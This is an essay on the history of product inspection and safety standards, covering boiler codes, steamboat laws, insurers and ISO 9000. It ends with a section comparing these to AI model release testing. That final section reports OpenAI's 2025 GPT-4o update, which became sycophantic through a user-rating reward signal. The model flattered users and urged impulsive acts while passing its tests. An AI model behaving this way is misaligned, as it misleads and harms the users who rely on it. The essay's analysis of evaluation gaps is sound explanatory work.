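Before the trial, 19% of the workers in the Indian plants checked and mended cloth. Deming had this kind of expense in mind when he told managers to "cease dependence on inspection to achieve quality". An inspector can remove a bad piece from the batch, but the process will keep producing bad pieces unless somebody changes it.

Often only a manager can change the process. Deming described a group of telephone interviewers who completed interviews on only 7% of their calls. Some did better than others, but when he plotted their results, nobody fell outside the control limits. Scolding the worst interviewer or copying the best would therefore have been pointless, because the low rate came from the way the whole job was set up. Managers could let the telephone ring for longer, supervise the interviewers better or rewrite the questionnaire. Deming thought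 that people who had removed special causes still had the important problems ahead of them.

On Toyota's assembly line, a worker who notices a fault pulls a cord, and a team leader comes to help. If they cannot fix the problem before the car reaches the end of that section, the line stops. The idea goes back to the Toyoda family's looms, which stopped automatically when a thread broke to avoid weaving flawed cloth. In a lock factory, a press that starts making bad springs might turn out thousands before a final inspector checks the first tray, whereas a worker with a cord could stop it after two or three.

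Stopping a line is expensive, so with the cord, as with Shewhart's limits, managers have to decide how many false alarms to accept. Toyota accepts many, because most calls for help are resolved before the line stops. Its managers also have to accept them in practice. If a foreman glares at everyone who pulls the cord, workers will let faults go by, much as workers at Springfield hid their spoiled parts.

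Inspection continued alongside these methods. Toyota's workers check the work that reaches them, simple devices reject parts that do not fit, and inspectors still examine finished cars. Deming objected to relying on inspection, but he kept acceptance sampling on his list of useful techniques, "where appropriate", along with testing products in the laboratory and in service. The Indian plants could trace faults to a loom or a design only because people still inspected the cloth. Outside buyers still rely on sampling, and the armed forces' sampling tables survive in civilian and international versions.

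### ISO 9000: better products or better paperwork?

Buyers who cannot visit a supplier to see how it works can ask for a certificate. The International Organization for Standardization published its ISO 9000 standards for managing quality in 1987. Companies are certified against one of these, ISO 9001, which covers matters such as keeping records, controlling how work is done and correcting the causes of faults. An outside auditor checks that the company does these things.

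The auditor examines the system and does not test the products. A factory could keep excellent records and follow every procedure while making locks that burglars can easily bump open. Later revisions tried to narrow this gap by putting more emphasis on customer satisfaction in 2000 and on risk in 2015. But a company still largely decides how good its products should be, and it is certified for having an orderly way to reach that level.

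The number of certificates is a poor guide to quality. In 2014 China had 342,180 registrations, Italy 168,960 and the United States 33,008, but it is implausible that Italian goods were five times as reliable as American ones. Companies often seek certification because a customer requires it, and firms that are already well run may find it easier to get.

Better evidence comes from following companies over time. In *The Effect of Certification with the ISO 9000 Quality Management Standard*, Terlaak and King (2006) used eleven years of data on American factories. They found that factories grew faster after certification, but that improvements in their operations did not account for the growth. The effect was larger where buyers had more difficulty learning about suppliers, which suggests that the certificate worked mainly by reassuring buyers. In *Quality Management and Job Quality*, Levine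 and Toffel (2010) matched certified companies in California with similar uncertified ones. The certified companies were more likely to survive, and their sales, employment and wages grew faster. A certificate could bring these benefits by attracting customers even if the product stayed the same, so the evidence that certification helps companies is stronger than the evidence that it improves their products.

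## Where did standards bodies come from, and what did their standards do?

ISO 9001 came out of a system of committees that engineers had begun building about a century earlier. Employees of rival companies, often joined by their customers, used these committees to agree on voluntary specifications and test methods. Writing a standard takes time and can help a competitor, so they needed good reasons to do it.

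### Why competitors agree

When screw makers all cut the same thread, a lock factory can change supplier if the price goes up. Otherwise, it has to keep buying from the maker whose screws fit its locks. A shared thread also lets a screw maker sell to every lock factory in the country while setting up its machines for far fewer patterns. Makers whose customers cannot switch suppliers have the least reason to adopt a shared thread.

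In 1841 Joseph Whitworth, a Manchester toolmaker, proposed a single system of screw threads to Britain's civil engineers. He had collected screws from leading workshops and chosen something close to their average, with an angle of 55 degrees between the sides of the groove. In the 1860s William Sellers, a Philadelphia machine builder, proposed a different system to the Franklin Institute, an American engineering society. His threads had a 60-degree angle and flat tops instead of rounded ones, which made them easier to cut and check. Either kind holds a lock together well, but a half-inch Whitworth bolt has 12 threads to the inch and a half-inch Sellers bolt has 13, so a nut made for one jams on the other.

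With a compatibility standard like this, it matters more that everyone uses the same thread than which thread they use. A safety standard also has to be right, because people would die if every boiler maker agreed on plates that were too thin.

Buyers and sellers of materials also need to agree on how to test them. If a steel mill tests its rails by one method and the railway uses another, a rail can pass at the mill and fail on delivery, and the two sides have no shared basis for judging it.

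### Four founding bodies and their motives

In the 1880s Johann Bauschinger, who ran a testing laboratory in Munich, began holding meetings to agree on ways of testing building materials. These grew into the International Association for Testing Materials, formally established in 1895. According to the historians Yates and Murphy in *The Role of Firms in Industrial Standards Setting*, Bauschinger wanted both makers and buyers to take part so that neither could dominate.

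The association's American Section soon fought over steel rails. William Webster, who chaired its group on iron and steel, added many steel makers to the group because he thought they would help get the specifications used. Critics called the result a "Manufacturers' Specification" and said it was too lenient. Webster answered that the steel makers came to meetings, while the engineers who were supposed to balance them were too busy to attend.

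In 1902 the section broke away and became the American Society for Testing Materials, now ASTM. Its president, Charles Dudley, ran the chemical department of the Pennsylvania Railroad, a large buyer of steel. Under the new society's rules, producers could never outnumber consumers and independent experts combined.

British engineers admired the way American societies had worked together on rails. In 1901 Sir John Wolfe Barry organised the Engineering Standards Committee to standardise the steel sections used in railways and construction. The War Office, the Admiralty and the India Office bought a lot of engineering equipment, so they gave the committee money and suggested other things to standardise, such as locomotives. The committee's successor is the British Standards Institution.

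Congress created the National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, in 1901 to give the country accurate measurements. Its leaders also wanted a large part in setting industrial standards, but met intense resistance, according to *The Business of Standards and the Limits of Government*. The private American Engineering Standards Committee took on that role instead. Engineering societies founded it in 1918, when the war had increased the demand for standards, and modelled it on the British committee. It later became the American Standards Association, which the War Department asked for quality control standards in 1940.

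The engineers had their own motive apart from their employers' interests. Yates and Murphy, in *Engineering Rules*, describe standard setting as a way for engineers to prove their professional status.

### How the committees reached agreement

In 1898 the American Institute of Electrical Engineers argued about whether manufacturers should sit on a committee to standardise generators and motors. Cary Hutchinson, a professor, thought they would favour their own firms and should only advise the committee. Arthur Kennelly, a consulting engineer, said that leaving them out would be like "playing Hamlet with Hamlet left out". The institute appointed two engineers from General Electric, two from power companies that bought generators and motors, and two professors, one of whom also owned a company that made them.

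The 1918 American committee made this kind of balance a rule. Its working committees had to include producers, consumers and "general interests", and none of the three could hold a majority. Producers joined because they knew what factories could make and wanted to prevent requirements they couldn't meet. Consumers wanted dependable goods from more than one supplier. The general interests were mostly professors, consultants and others with no direct stake in a sale, who could keep either side from outvoting the other.

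In the procedure that grew up around this rule, a committee circulates a draft and its members vote in writing. Anyone who votes no gives reasons, and the committee has to answer each one by changing the draft or explaining why it will not. The committee then votes again, and the public can comment after the draft is approved. Participants are expected to argue from technical data. For example, one small laboratory complained that a proposed requirement for twenty site measurements a year would be a burden, but it based its objection on the lack of evidence that so many were necessary.

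The drawback is that committees work slowly. In 1987, an American committee began revising a standard for measuring radio noise from electrical equipment, and it was still at work in 1991. Its members voted on eleven drafts, including at least four versions of the eleventh.

In one of those ballots, the 57 members included 14 from government, 12 from universities and 11 producers, but only two classed as consumers. The producers could not have passed anything on their own, though they far outnumbered the consumers. Some of the government members may also have represented users.

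From the late 1980s, computer companies increasingly avoided the delay by forming consortia with a few firms that shared their aims. Yates told MIT Sloan that the newer bodies are "trading speed for balance". Even when votes are formally balanced, some members can have more power than others. Only four of the World Wide Web Consortium's roughly 400 members made web browsers in 2014, but a web standard is useless if browser makers ignore it.

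### A boiler that passed its inspections

Safety standards are harder to agree on than screw-thread standards because someone usually has to pay for a stronger product. The best-known case is the boiler code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* reports more than 2,000 American boiler explosions in the society's first decade, which began in 1880. About 100,000 boilers were in service by 1890, so roughly one in 500 exploded each year. The rate was probably higher, since fewer boilers were in service earlier in the decade. Federal law covered steamboats, but no state had a legal code for factory boilers.

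On 20 March 1905, a boiler exploded at the R. B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts (City of Brockton, *The Grover Disaster*, 2018). The front of the boiler flew 211 feet. One wing of the factory collapsed and caught fire with workers trapped inside, and 58 people died. Counts of the injured range from 117 to 150.

The boiler dated from 1891, and inspectors had examined it throughout its life. The last internal inspection, on 28 December 1904, found no defects. The factory then left the boiler idle until the day before the explosion, according to The Locomotive's *The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (1905). A safety plug that would have melted if the water had run low was still intact.

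*The Locomotive* blamed a hidden crack in a "lap seam". A boiler shell is a steel plate rolled into a cylinder, and in a lap seam the edges overlap, with rivets through both layers. The overlap keeps the shell from being quite round, so the plate bends slightly there whenever the pressure rises. Over the years this bending can start a crack on the inner face of the joint, where the other layer hides it. In a "butt seam" the edges meet end to end under riveted strips, so the shell can be round.

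Five boiler experts told the inquest that no known test could find such a crack. *The Locomotive*, which reported this, belonged to the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, whose own inspector had passed the boiler, so it had a stake in the finding. But two of the five experts were state inspectors, and they agreed with the three from insurance companies. The district attorney found nobody criminally responsible but put the moral blame on whoever had devised this type of boiler, in effect calling it a design fault.

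A centenary article in the *National Board Bulletin* (2005), an inspectors' magazine, adds that the factory's chief engineer, David Rockwell, reportedly distrusted the boiler and used it reluctantly, even though it had an inspection certificate.

### What engineers already knew

Most of this was already known in 1905. The Franklin Institute had investigated steamboat explosions in the 1830s and published boiler standards in 1836. Hartford drew up its own specifications in 1888, and the boiler makers' trade association adopted them the next year, according to Brennan's timeline in *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years*. The timeline also shows that butt seams were introduced before 1900. In December 1897, the magazine *American Machinist* published an article about a lap-seam explosion "and its lesson". Bowditch, a museum curator, later had it reprinted as a warning to people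 who run old boilers.

So engineers already knew how to build a safer boiler, and the code was needed to get makers to build it. A butt seam needs extra strips and more rivets, and a careful maker who charged for them could lose the order to a careless one whose cheaper boiler looked just as good. The main thing engineers still could not do was find a hidden crack. Brennan dates the first X-ray examination of a welded boiler drum to the 1930s.

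Massachusetts acted first. After two years of legislative work, it established a five-member Board of Boiler Rules, which published its rules in 1908, according to ASME's *Engineering History*. The rules limited cast-iron boilers to 25 pounds per square inch and set requirements for rivets and safety plugs.

Other states then began to write their own rules, and the differences were a nuisance for manufacturers who sold in several states. One official in the campaign for uniform laws said he had seen a boiler with 22 stamps, one for each authority that required its own. A single national code would protect the public and save boiler makers money.

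Edward Meier, who proposed the code as ASME's president in 1911, was also president of a boiler company. John Stevens, a former member of the Massachusetts board, chaired the resulting committee. Its other original members were Meier, two more boiler makers, a steel producer, an insurance engineer and two professors. The three boiler makers alone held more than a third of the seats, which is the usual limit for any single interest on a safety standards committee under present American rules. Boiler users had seats only on a separate advisory committee, which approved the code unanimously.

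Some manufacturers opposed limits on steam pressure, and several railway managers wanted different inspection rules. John C. Parker, a Philadelphia engineer in the boiler business, protested in 1914 against state control of boiler design and accused ASME of trying to sabotage his company.

### What the first code required

The code came out in 1915 as the 1914 edition, a 114-page book. Its committee wrote that the rules would secure safe boilers without "departing too widely from present practice".

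One rule set the highest pressure at which a boiler could run. It multiplied the strength of the steel by the thickness of the plate and by the strength of the seam as a fraction of the solid plate's. It then divided the result by the boiler's radius, which gives the pressure at which the shell should burst, and divided again by a factor of safety of five. The Brockton boiler was 72 inches across, with plates three eighths of an inch thick. If its steel broke at 55,000 pounds per square inch and its seam was 70% as strong as the plate, both plausible figures for the period, it should have burst at

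55,000 × 0.375 × 0.70 ÷ 36 ≈ 401 pounds per square inch.

The permitted pressure would have been a fifth of that, or about 80. The seam could then lose up to four fifths of its strength before the boiler burst in normal use. A deep enough crack can weaken it that much, and the calculation cannot account for a crack that nobody has found.

The code therefore also covered design. It required butt seams on new boilers more than 36 inches across, so nobody could have built the Brockton boiler under it. The committee was more lenient with old boilers. Bowditch notes that the code bars lap-seam boilers from high-pressure service once they are more than 20 years old. The Brockton boiler was 13 when it exploded, so that limit alone would have left it running for several more years. Scrapping all the old lap-seam boilers at once would have caused the kind of hardship for owners that the committee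 wanted to avoid.

### How a voluntary text became law

ASME was a private society and could not make anyone follow its code, but states could, and copying it into law saved them from writing their own.

In California, for example, the Industrial Accident Commission's *Tentative Boiler Safety Orders* (1916), a draft for public hearings, included ASME's 1914 code, with changes to ten paragraphs on existing boilers. The draft still allowed new boilers without ASME's stamp, but they would need a joint inspection by the commission and another certified inspector. They would also need a factor of safety of at least six instead of five, which would lower the permitted pressure in the example above from 80 pounds to 67.

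Massachusetts uses a more general method. *Duties of Board of Boiler Rules* (Massachusetts General Laws, 2021) lets the board adopt rules written by a recognised engineering organisation, which "have the force of law" once the state has filed them. The board has used this power to adopt the 2019 edition of ASME's code for power boilers (Massachusetts Board of Boiler Rules, *522 CMR 2.00*). This practice is called incorporation by reference. Because the board adopts a specific edition, ASME's later revisions don't change what Massachusetts requires until the board adopts them.

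States with the same boiler code could still enforce it differently, since one might accept an inspector whom its neighbour thought unqualified. In December 1919 Carl Myers, Ohio's chief boiler inspector, and six other chief inspectors formed the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors to work for "one code, one inspector, and one stamp". By 1924, makers had put the National Board's mark on 20,000 boilers.

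Adoption was slow. South Carolina's Boiler Safety Act dates from 2005, a century after Brockton. According to ASME, all the Canadian provinces and 49 of the 50 states have now put parts of the code into law.

### What the code achieved and what it cost

ASME calls the safety record of equipment built to its code outstanding. *Pressure vessel safety*, an article in a journal from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the US, also credits codes and standards for the reliability of such equipment. Neither compares states that adopted the code early with similar states that waited, which would be a much better test. Steel and manufacturing methods improved over the same decades, and electric motors replaced many factory steam engines. The case for the code is strongest on lap seams, because it stopped makers from building large new boilers with a design known to be dangerous. This almost certainly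 saved lives, but the number is unknown.

A standard can also preserve a poor choice. Whitworth's thread was close to the average of what British workshops already used, and Britain kept it for more than a century. British and American nuts and bolts did not fit each other during the Second World War, and the two countries did not agree on a common thread, which used Sellers's 60-degree angle, until 1948. By then they had to take account of an enormous number of existing machines and spare parts.

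A boiler code could do the same with materials and methods of construction, particularly since its writers started from existing practice. ASME tried to prevent this by keeping a permanent committee. A maker who wanted to use a new material could send the committee test data and request a rule change. ASME's *Rules for Construction of Unfired Pressure Vessels* (1944), a later section of the code for tanks that hold pressure without a fire beneath them, went through nine revisions between 1927 and 1943. The committee quickly accepted welding, which eventually replaced riveted seams. Brennan's timeline puts both the first welded power boiler drum and the first one certified under the code in the 1930s.

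The code's size is part of its burden. It grew from 114 small pages in 1914 to more than 16,000 much larger ones by 2001, and it now fills 28 books, 12 of them on parts for nuclear power plants. More than 800 volunteers work on it at any one time. A large manufacturer can pay staff to keep up with the code and sit on its committees, while a small one has to read the finished code without that help. This gives established firms an advantage, even when nobody on a committee is trying to keep competitors out.

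## Did outside inspectors and insurers make products safer?

A code such as ASME's can ensure that a new boiler is strong, but its owner may then feed it muddy water for ten years or hang extra weights on its safety valve. Boilers therefore have to be inspected again after they go into use. Government inspectors and insurance companies both began doing this in the nineteenth century. People also counted boiler explosions, so boilers give better evidence than most products of whether outside inspection worked.

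### Experiments in a quarry

Most steamboat explosions on the Mississippi and its tributaries happened at or near docks, according to *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994). The pumps that fed water to the boilers ran off the main drive shaft, so they stopped whenever the boat did. Crews kept making steam to save time at departure, so the water level fell and the exposed metal overheated and weakened. Some engineers had served apprenticeships of only three months. The historian Louis Hunter estimated that explosions on American steamboats killed about 3,270 people between 1816 and 1848.

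Alabama required steamboat inspections in 1826, and several other states followed. Their laws covered only travel within each state and had almost no effect, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*.

In 1830 the boilers of the *Helen McGregor* exploded near Memphis and killed about 60 people. Congress passed no law, but the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute to investigate. Historians regard this as the first federal grant for scientific research. Between 1831 and 1836 a team under Alexander Dallas Bache, a professor in Philadelphia, ran experiments that included blowing up test boilers in a quarry.

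The team disproved the popular theory that water in an overheated boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen, which then detonated. They also found that pumping cold water into very hot steam lowered the pressure, and the more water they injected, the further it fell. This contradicted another popular theory, that the water would flash into more steam and burst the shell. The experiments also showed that a boiler could explode without any sudden rise in pressure. This finding matters most for inspection, because a boiler that bursts at its ordinary pressure must have had a weakness that somebody might have found beforehand.

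Few people on the rivers learned of these results. The Institute printed 500 copies of its report and also published it in its journal. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents issued 10,000 copies of a new report that quoted it at length. As late as 1866, an English jury blamed exploding gases for a burst boiler in Leicester. Marten, in *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions*, thought the cause was a manhole that had weakened the shell.

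### A weak law and a strong one

In April 1838 the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people, and Congress passed the first federal safety law that year. Local federal judges appointed inspectors, who had to examine each boiler twice a year. The law did not say what they should look for. The inspector's only income was the $5 the owner paid for each inspection, so he had little reason to be thorough or to make trouble. Many inspections were perfunctory, and some were fraudulent.

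The 1838 law also relied on the courts. An explosion counted as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise, and crew members could face manslaughter charges. Very few people sued, partly because many owners had no money to pay damages.

The second law, in 1852, created a federal Steamboat Inspection Service, which the government paid for. It limited boilers to a working pressure of 110 pounds per square inch, and every year inspectors tested each boiler with water at one and a half times its working pressure. Boats needed a reliable water supply and a safety valve in a locked case, so that the crew couldn't tamper with it. Boiler makers had to use iron plates stamped with their quality, and inspectors could license engineers and pilots. Western owners wanted the change, partly because they would no longer pay for inspections. They also persuaded Congress to drop the rule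 that treated an explosion as evidence of negligence.

### What the explosion rates show

Langlois and colleagues compared explosions with traffic, measured in person-miles (one passenger or crew member carried one mile). Traffic on the western rivers grew from about 50 million person-miles in 1825 to about 2 billion in 1852. Explosions per million person-miles fell from 0.101 in 1830 to 0.0079 in 1852 and 0.0022 in 1853.

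The 1830 figure is a poor starting point. The rate was only 0.016 the year before and 0.011 the year after. The paper also lists the same mileage for 1830 as for 1828, although the fleet's tonnage was 29% larger in 1830, so the 1830 rate is probably too high. Single years are unreliable because the figures imply just 16 explosions in 1852 and five in 1853, so combining years gives a steadier picture.

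| Years | Explosions | Explosions per million person-miles | Deaths per million person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–32 | 31 | 0.032 | 0.23 |
| 1833–38 | 59 | 0.023 | 0.28 |
| 1839–45 | 61 | 0.010 | 0.08 |
| 1846–52 | 90 | 0.008 | 0.10 |
| 1853–60 | 47 | 0.002 | 0.03 |

In 1966 the historian John Burke credited regulation with making steamboats safer. He argued that the unregulated system had failed, and that public outcry and scientific advice overcame the belief that owners' self-interest would keep passengers safe. Langlois and colleagues answer that travel had been getting safer all along. They credit many small improvements by mechanics and boat builders, such as a separate pump, adopted shortly before 1852, that kept feeding water to the boilers at the dock. Ownership also became more concentrated, which gave each owner more reason to supervise the crew.

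Both accounts fit what people saw at the time. The number of explosions rose from about four in 1825 to 16 in 1850, even as the risk per mile fell. A contributor to Scientific American remembered that, before the 1852 law, three explosions in one week killed more than 200 people.

To separate the law's effect from the general trend, Langlois and colleagues modeled the logarithm of each year's explosion rate using the year, the average age of the fleet, how crowded the boats were, and a variable that was 0 until 1852 and 1 from 1853. The coefficient on that last variable was −1.049, which means explosions after the law were about 65% less frequent than the other factors would predict (e^−1.049 ≈ 0.35). The same method gave a fall of about 83% for deaths, though that equation fitted the data much less well. A similar variable for the 1838 law was never statistically significant. The explosion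 rate did halve after 1838, but in the equation the general trend accounts for this.

The researchers also tested other start dates. If the new pumps had caused the sudden drop, a variable starting in 1848 or 1850 should have been significant, but neither was. Variables starting in 1854 and 1856 were significant but weaker than the one for 1852.

If the pre-law trend had continued, the rate in 1853 would have been 0.0095, more than four times the actual rate. Given the traffic in 1853–60, there would have been about 130 explosions over those years instead of 47. But by 1860 the actual rate was only 42% below the trend, so the law may partly have brought forward improvements that would have come anyway.

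Langlois and colleagues suggest that the government's research may have done more for safety than its regulations did. Their equations do not test this, because none includes a measure of research. Their results support Burke's view of the 1852 law, and the death rate per mile had not been falling in the years just before that law. The paper is more convincing about the longer trend and about the 1838 law, which made no measurable difference.

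They think that the annual water test was especially important. But Marten knew of old boilers that had passed such a test at double their working pressure despite being dangerously corroded. He preferred frequent examinations of every part, inside and out. He had an interest in recommending these examinations, since he was chief engineer of a company that sold them. Still, a test lasting a few minutes cannot reproduce months of heat and strain. The law's licences and locked valves may also have mattered as much as the water test, and the study cannot separate their effects because it uses one variable for the whole law.

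The law did not end the disasters. In April 1865 three of the four boilers on the *Sultana* exploded near Memphis, and more than 1,500 people died.

### Inspection that came with an insurance policy

The federal law did not cover boilers on land. In 1869 Scientific American's *Boiler Explosions* pointed out that there were hundreds of land boilers for every one on the water, and that they had almost no state supervision.

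Private inspection of land boilers had already started in Manchester. In 1855 the engineer William Fairbairn helped found an association that inspected its members' boilers for 30 shillings each a year. One of his aims was to remove "any pretence for Government inspection", according to Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*. The association at first refused to insure the boilers because it thought insurance would make owners careless. But if an inspected boiler burst, the association lost nothing, and many steam users wanted more than advice. From 1859 rival companies offered inspection and insurance together, and they took so much business that in 1864 the association agreed to accept financial liability too. Two years later the Hartford company started the same business in the United States.

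Half a century later, Fitch reported in *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting* (1916) that American boiler insurers spent about half their premiums on inspection. In 1915 inspectors found 178,992 defects and classed 22,077 of them as dangerous. The most common defect was scale stuck to the metal, and the most common dangerous defect was faulty tubes, with 6,683 cases. Forty boilers had no pressure gauge. Over ten years, inspectors found nearly 1.7 million defects and judged 184,240, or about 11%, to be dangerous.

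These figures show that inspectors found real problems, but not how many explosions they prevented. A boiler with a dangerous defect might have run for years without bursting, and the people who decided which defects were dangerous worked for an employer that sold inspections.

Fitch's formula for the yearly premium combined charges for inspection and insurance. The insurer charged $25 per boiler for inspection and overheads, adjusted for the district because inspectors had to travel further in some places. It then added $2 for each $1,000 of cover, plus 10 cents per boiler for each $1,000. A factory with three boilers and $50,000 of cover would pay $75 for inspection and overheads and $115 for the cover, or $190 before the district adjustment.

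### When an insurer has a reason to look

An insurer that pays for explosions has a reason to prevent them, and Fitch warned that companies which saved money on inspection risked much larger losses. But this incentive was weak when policies were small. Fitch describes an early policy that covered two boilers and their surroundings for $4,000 in all, at $40 a year. If half the premium went on inspection, as it did in Fitch's day, the insurer spent $20 a year inspecting them. Around 1890, roughly one American boiler in 500 exploded each year. At that rate, even if every explosion cost the full $4,000, the expected loss on the two boilers was only $16 a year, so the insurer would have saved money by never inspecting them.

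Inspectors kept travelling partly because customers wanted them. A manufacturer would much rather avoid an explosion than collect a payment after one. Bartrip reports that British steam users often bought a token policy, covering perhaps £100, just to get cheap inspections. Insurers with so little at stake sometimes did not bother to inspect. By 1916, American policies for several hundred thousand dollars were not unusual, so an insurer had far more to lose from a neglected boiler.

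The arrangement also depended on explosions being fairly frequent. An insurer that covered thousands of boilers could learn which kinds were risky and whether its inspections reduced claims. Fitch knew, for example, that sawmill boilers exploded more often than those of street railways and power companies, probably because sawmills maintained them poorly. Yet the railway and power company boilers cost insurers more than average. An insurer that saw one explosion in twenty years could not have used such comparisons to set its prices.

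An insurer must also be able to tell what caused a loss so that its inspectors know what to look for. Marten collected records of 1,046 explosions up to 1866 and found a likely cause for 649. Corrosion and wear accounted for 145, excess pressure for 137, and faulty construction or neglected repairs for 125. Another 119 began with the collapse of an internal tube, and 114 with low water, scale or a badly set boiler. Only nine came from outside events such as lightning. An inspector could have found many of these problems in advance, and the owner could have fixed them.

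Finally, the insurer has to be able to pay. For many years American companies thought about $5,000 of cover per boiler was enough. The Brockton explosion killed 58 people and caused an estimated $250,000 of property damage, and Fitch thought such catastrophes were as hard to predict as earthquakes. Many boilers could also explode together, as 36 did at Shamokin, Pennsylvania, in 1894. As policies grew, insurers increasingly bought reinsurance, paying other insurers to take part of the risk. Insurance against harm from AI would have to meet the same conditions.

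Insurers also had limited power over a bad boiler. They could refuse to renew the policy, but they could not order the owner to stop using it. The chairman of one British company told Parliament that some boilers it had rejected stayed in use, sometimes with disastrous results. Many owners did not want to stop production for an internal examination, so the company had to inspect only the outside or give up the customer.

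### A testing laboratory and a collapsing wheel

Fire insurers had a similar interest in electrical goods. In 1893 they sent a young engineer, William Merrill, to examine the wiring at the Chicago world's fair. The next year, with their backing, he set up a testing laboratory in Chicago that became Underwriters Laboratories. Boiler inspectors returned to the same machine year after year, but Merrill's staff tested samples of a product before people bought it. If the samples passed, the manufacturer could put the laboratory's label on its goods, and inspectors visited the factory to check that later goods matched the samples.

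The laboratory paid nothing if a wire it had labelled started a fire, but the insurers behind it would have to pay for the building. Manufacturers paid for the tests, as steamboat owners had paid their inspectors under the 1838 law. Unlike those inspectors, the laboratory had a reason to be strict, because if it passed bad wire, it would have lost the insurers' trust and its label would have lost its value.

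The law gave manufacturers another reason to inspect their goods. Traditionally, a careless manufacturer was usually liable only to its direct buyers, so a customer who bought from a dealer had no claim against it. In 1916 New York's highest court changed this in *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Company*. Donald MacPherson had bought a Buick from a dealer and was hurt when one of its wooden wheels collapsed. Buick had bought the wheel from another company, but there was evidence that a reasonable inspection would have found the fault.

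Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that a maker must make a product carefully if the product is likely to be dangerous when badly made and the maker knows that people other than the buyer will use it without testing it again. He found that Buick should have put the car's parts through "ordinary and simple tests". In 1873 a New York court had excused the maker of a boiler that exploded and damaged a neighbour's property. Cardozo treated that case as different, partly because the buyer had tested the boiler himself.

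Liability applies even to makers that no inspector visits, but it works only if victims can sue and defendants can pay. Buick could pay, but many steamboat owners could not. In Victorian Britain, an injured worker who sued his employer usually lost if a fellow worker's carelessness had caused the accident. One boiler maker told a parliamentary committee in 1871 that "nobody seems to suffer very much except those who are hurt by the explosion".

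Better legal rights for victims also gave insurers more reason to inspect. Fitch observed that new state laws on liability and workers' compensation had made an explosion more expensive for the owner, who therefore needed more insurance.

### Land boilers before and after inspection

Britain has the longest series of figures for boilers on land. Recorded explosions rose from 104 in the 1840s to 248 in the 1850s and 483 in the 1860s, and deaths rose from 209 to 486 and then 710. Some of the increase came from better records and greater use of steam. But from about 1840 to 1869, deaths grew faster than the horsepower of stationary engines, even though private inspection began in 1855.

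This does not show that the inspectors were useless, because in 1870 they examined fewer than 20,000 of an estimated 100,000 to 200,000 boilers nationwide. The firms that paid for inspection also tended to be those already maintaining their boilers well, so a good safety record among inspected boilers could come from the inspection, the owners, or both. The same problem affects a monthly report from the Hartford company, reprinted in HackerNoon's *The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company*. It listed nine serious explosions that killed 99 people and noted that none of the boilers was under the company's care.

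Deaths from boiler explosions in Britain then fell from an average of 71 a year in the 1860s to 41 a year between 1878 and 1885, while the use of boilers grew dramatically. Parliament had not made inspection compulsory. An act of 1882 only required owners to report explosions and allowed the Board of Trade to investigate them. Private inspection probably helped, but so did better boilers. Makers began replacing wrought iron with stronger mild steel from 1865, and in the 1870s they generally adopted drilled holes and machine riveting. Bartrip lists better medical care, more careful managers and workers, and an employers' liability law of 1880 as other possible causes. Recorded explosions fell much less than deaths, from about 48 a year to 41, which suggests that part of the improvement came from people surviving explosions or being further away from them. We can't tell from these figures how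 much each cause contributed.

The American figures are even harder to use. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* reports that Hartford counted 170 explosions in 1880, with 259 people killed and 555 injured. ASME gives 159 explosions for the same year. *Steam*, a boiler maker's handbook, lists 198 explosions in 1887, with 652 people killed or badly hurt. Explosions had gone up and casualties down, but without yearly counts of the boilers in use, neither figure can be turned into a rate.

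Locomotive boilers are a better test because their inspection was compulsory. Railways had mostly left them uninsured, and explosions had been frequent and expensive. A few years before Fitch wrote, the federal government issued rules on their design, construction and inspection, and he reported a noticeable decrease in explosions in the latest year or two of statistics. Aldrich (2007), in *Running Out of Steam*, checked the federal inspection bureau's claims against published and unpublished records and concluded that the bureau sharply reduced locomotive defects through the 1920s, though at a high cost. After 1932 the improvement stalled.

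Compulsory inspection of land boilers spread slowly from state to state. Alabama, the first state to act on steamboats, became the 49th to pass a boiler safety act, and its inspections began in 2004, according to the Alabama Department of Labor. Claims Journal (2017) reports that Missouri issues more than 20,000 inspection certificates a year for boilers and pressure vessels, and that inspectors typically find about 2,000 in dangerous condition. St. Louis was exempt from the state's regular inspection law. In April 2017, a van-sized boiler blew out of a box factory there and landed in a linen company's offices.

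## Can AI models and their work be inspected as factory goods were?

A company that evaluates a finished AI model to decide whether to release it is doing something close to final inspection. Each decision has higher stakes than in a lock factory, because millions of people may use that one model the next day. Companies also inspect the code their agents write, and there is so much of it that it is more like the output of a production line. AI developers have already run into several of the problems that troubled factory inspectors.

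### A model that passed its tests

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a failed update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model "sycophantic". It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several training changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One added a reward signal (a score that training tries to raise) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Similarly, a lock can stick even though every part is within its tolerance.

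Before the release, OpenAI ran the combined model on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and tested whether it would help people do harm. Experienced staff also talked with it at length, in what the company calls "vibe checks". A small number of users then tried it in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product. The fixed tests generally looked good and the users liked the new version, but some of the expert testers thought it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its published rules for its models discourage it.

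OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

At Springfield, many parts of the M1 rifle failed their gauges but worked anyway. GPT-4o, by contrast, passed its tests but was unfit for use because it flattered users. The A/B test measured whether people liked the answers, so it not only missed the flattery but rewarded it.

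OpenAI described one case in which testers' doubts were right, which does not show that their feelings should always outweigh the numbers. Outsiders cannot tell how often testers have doubted a model that turned out fine. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was only qualitative.

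### Who can say no

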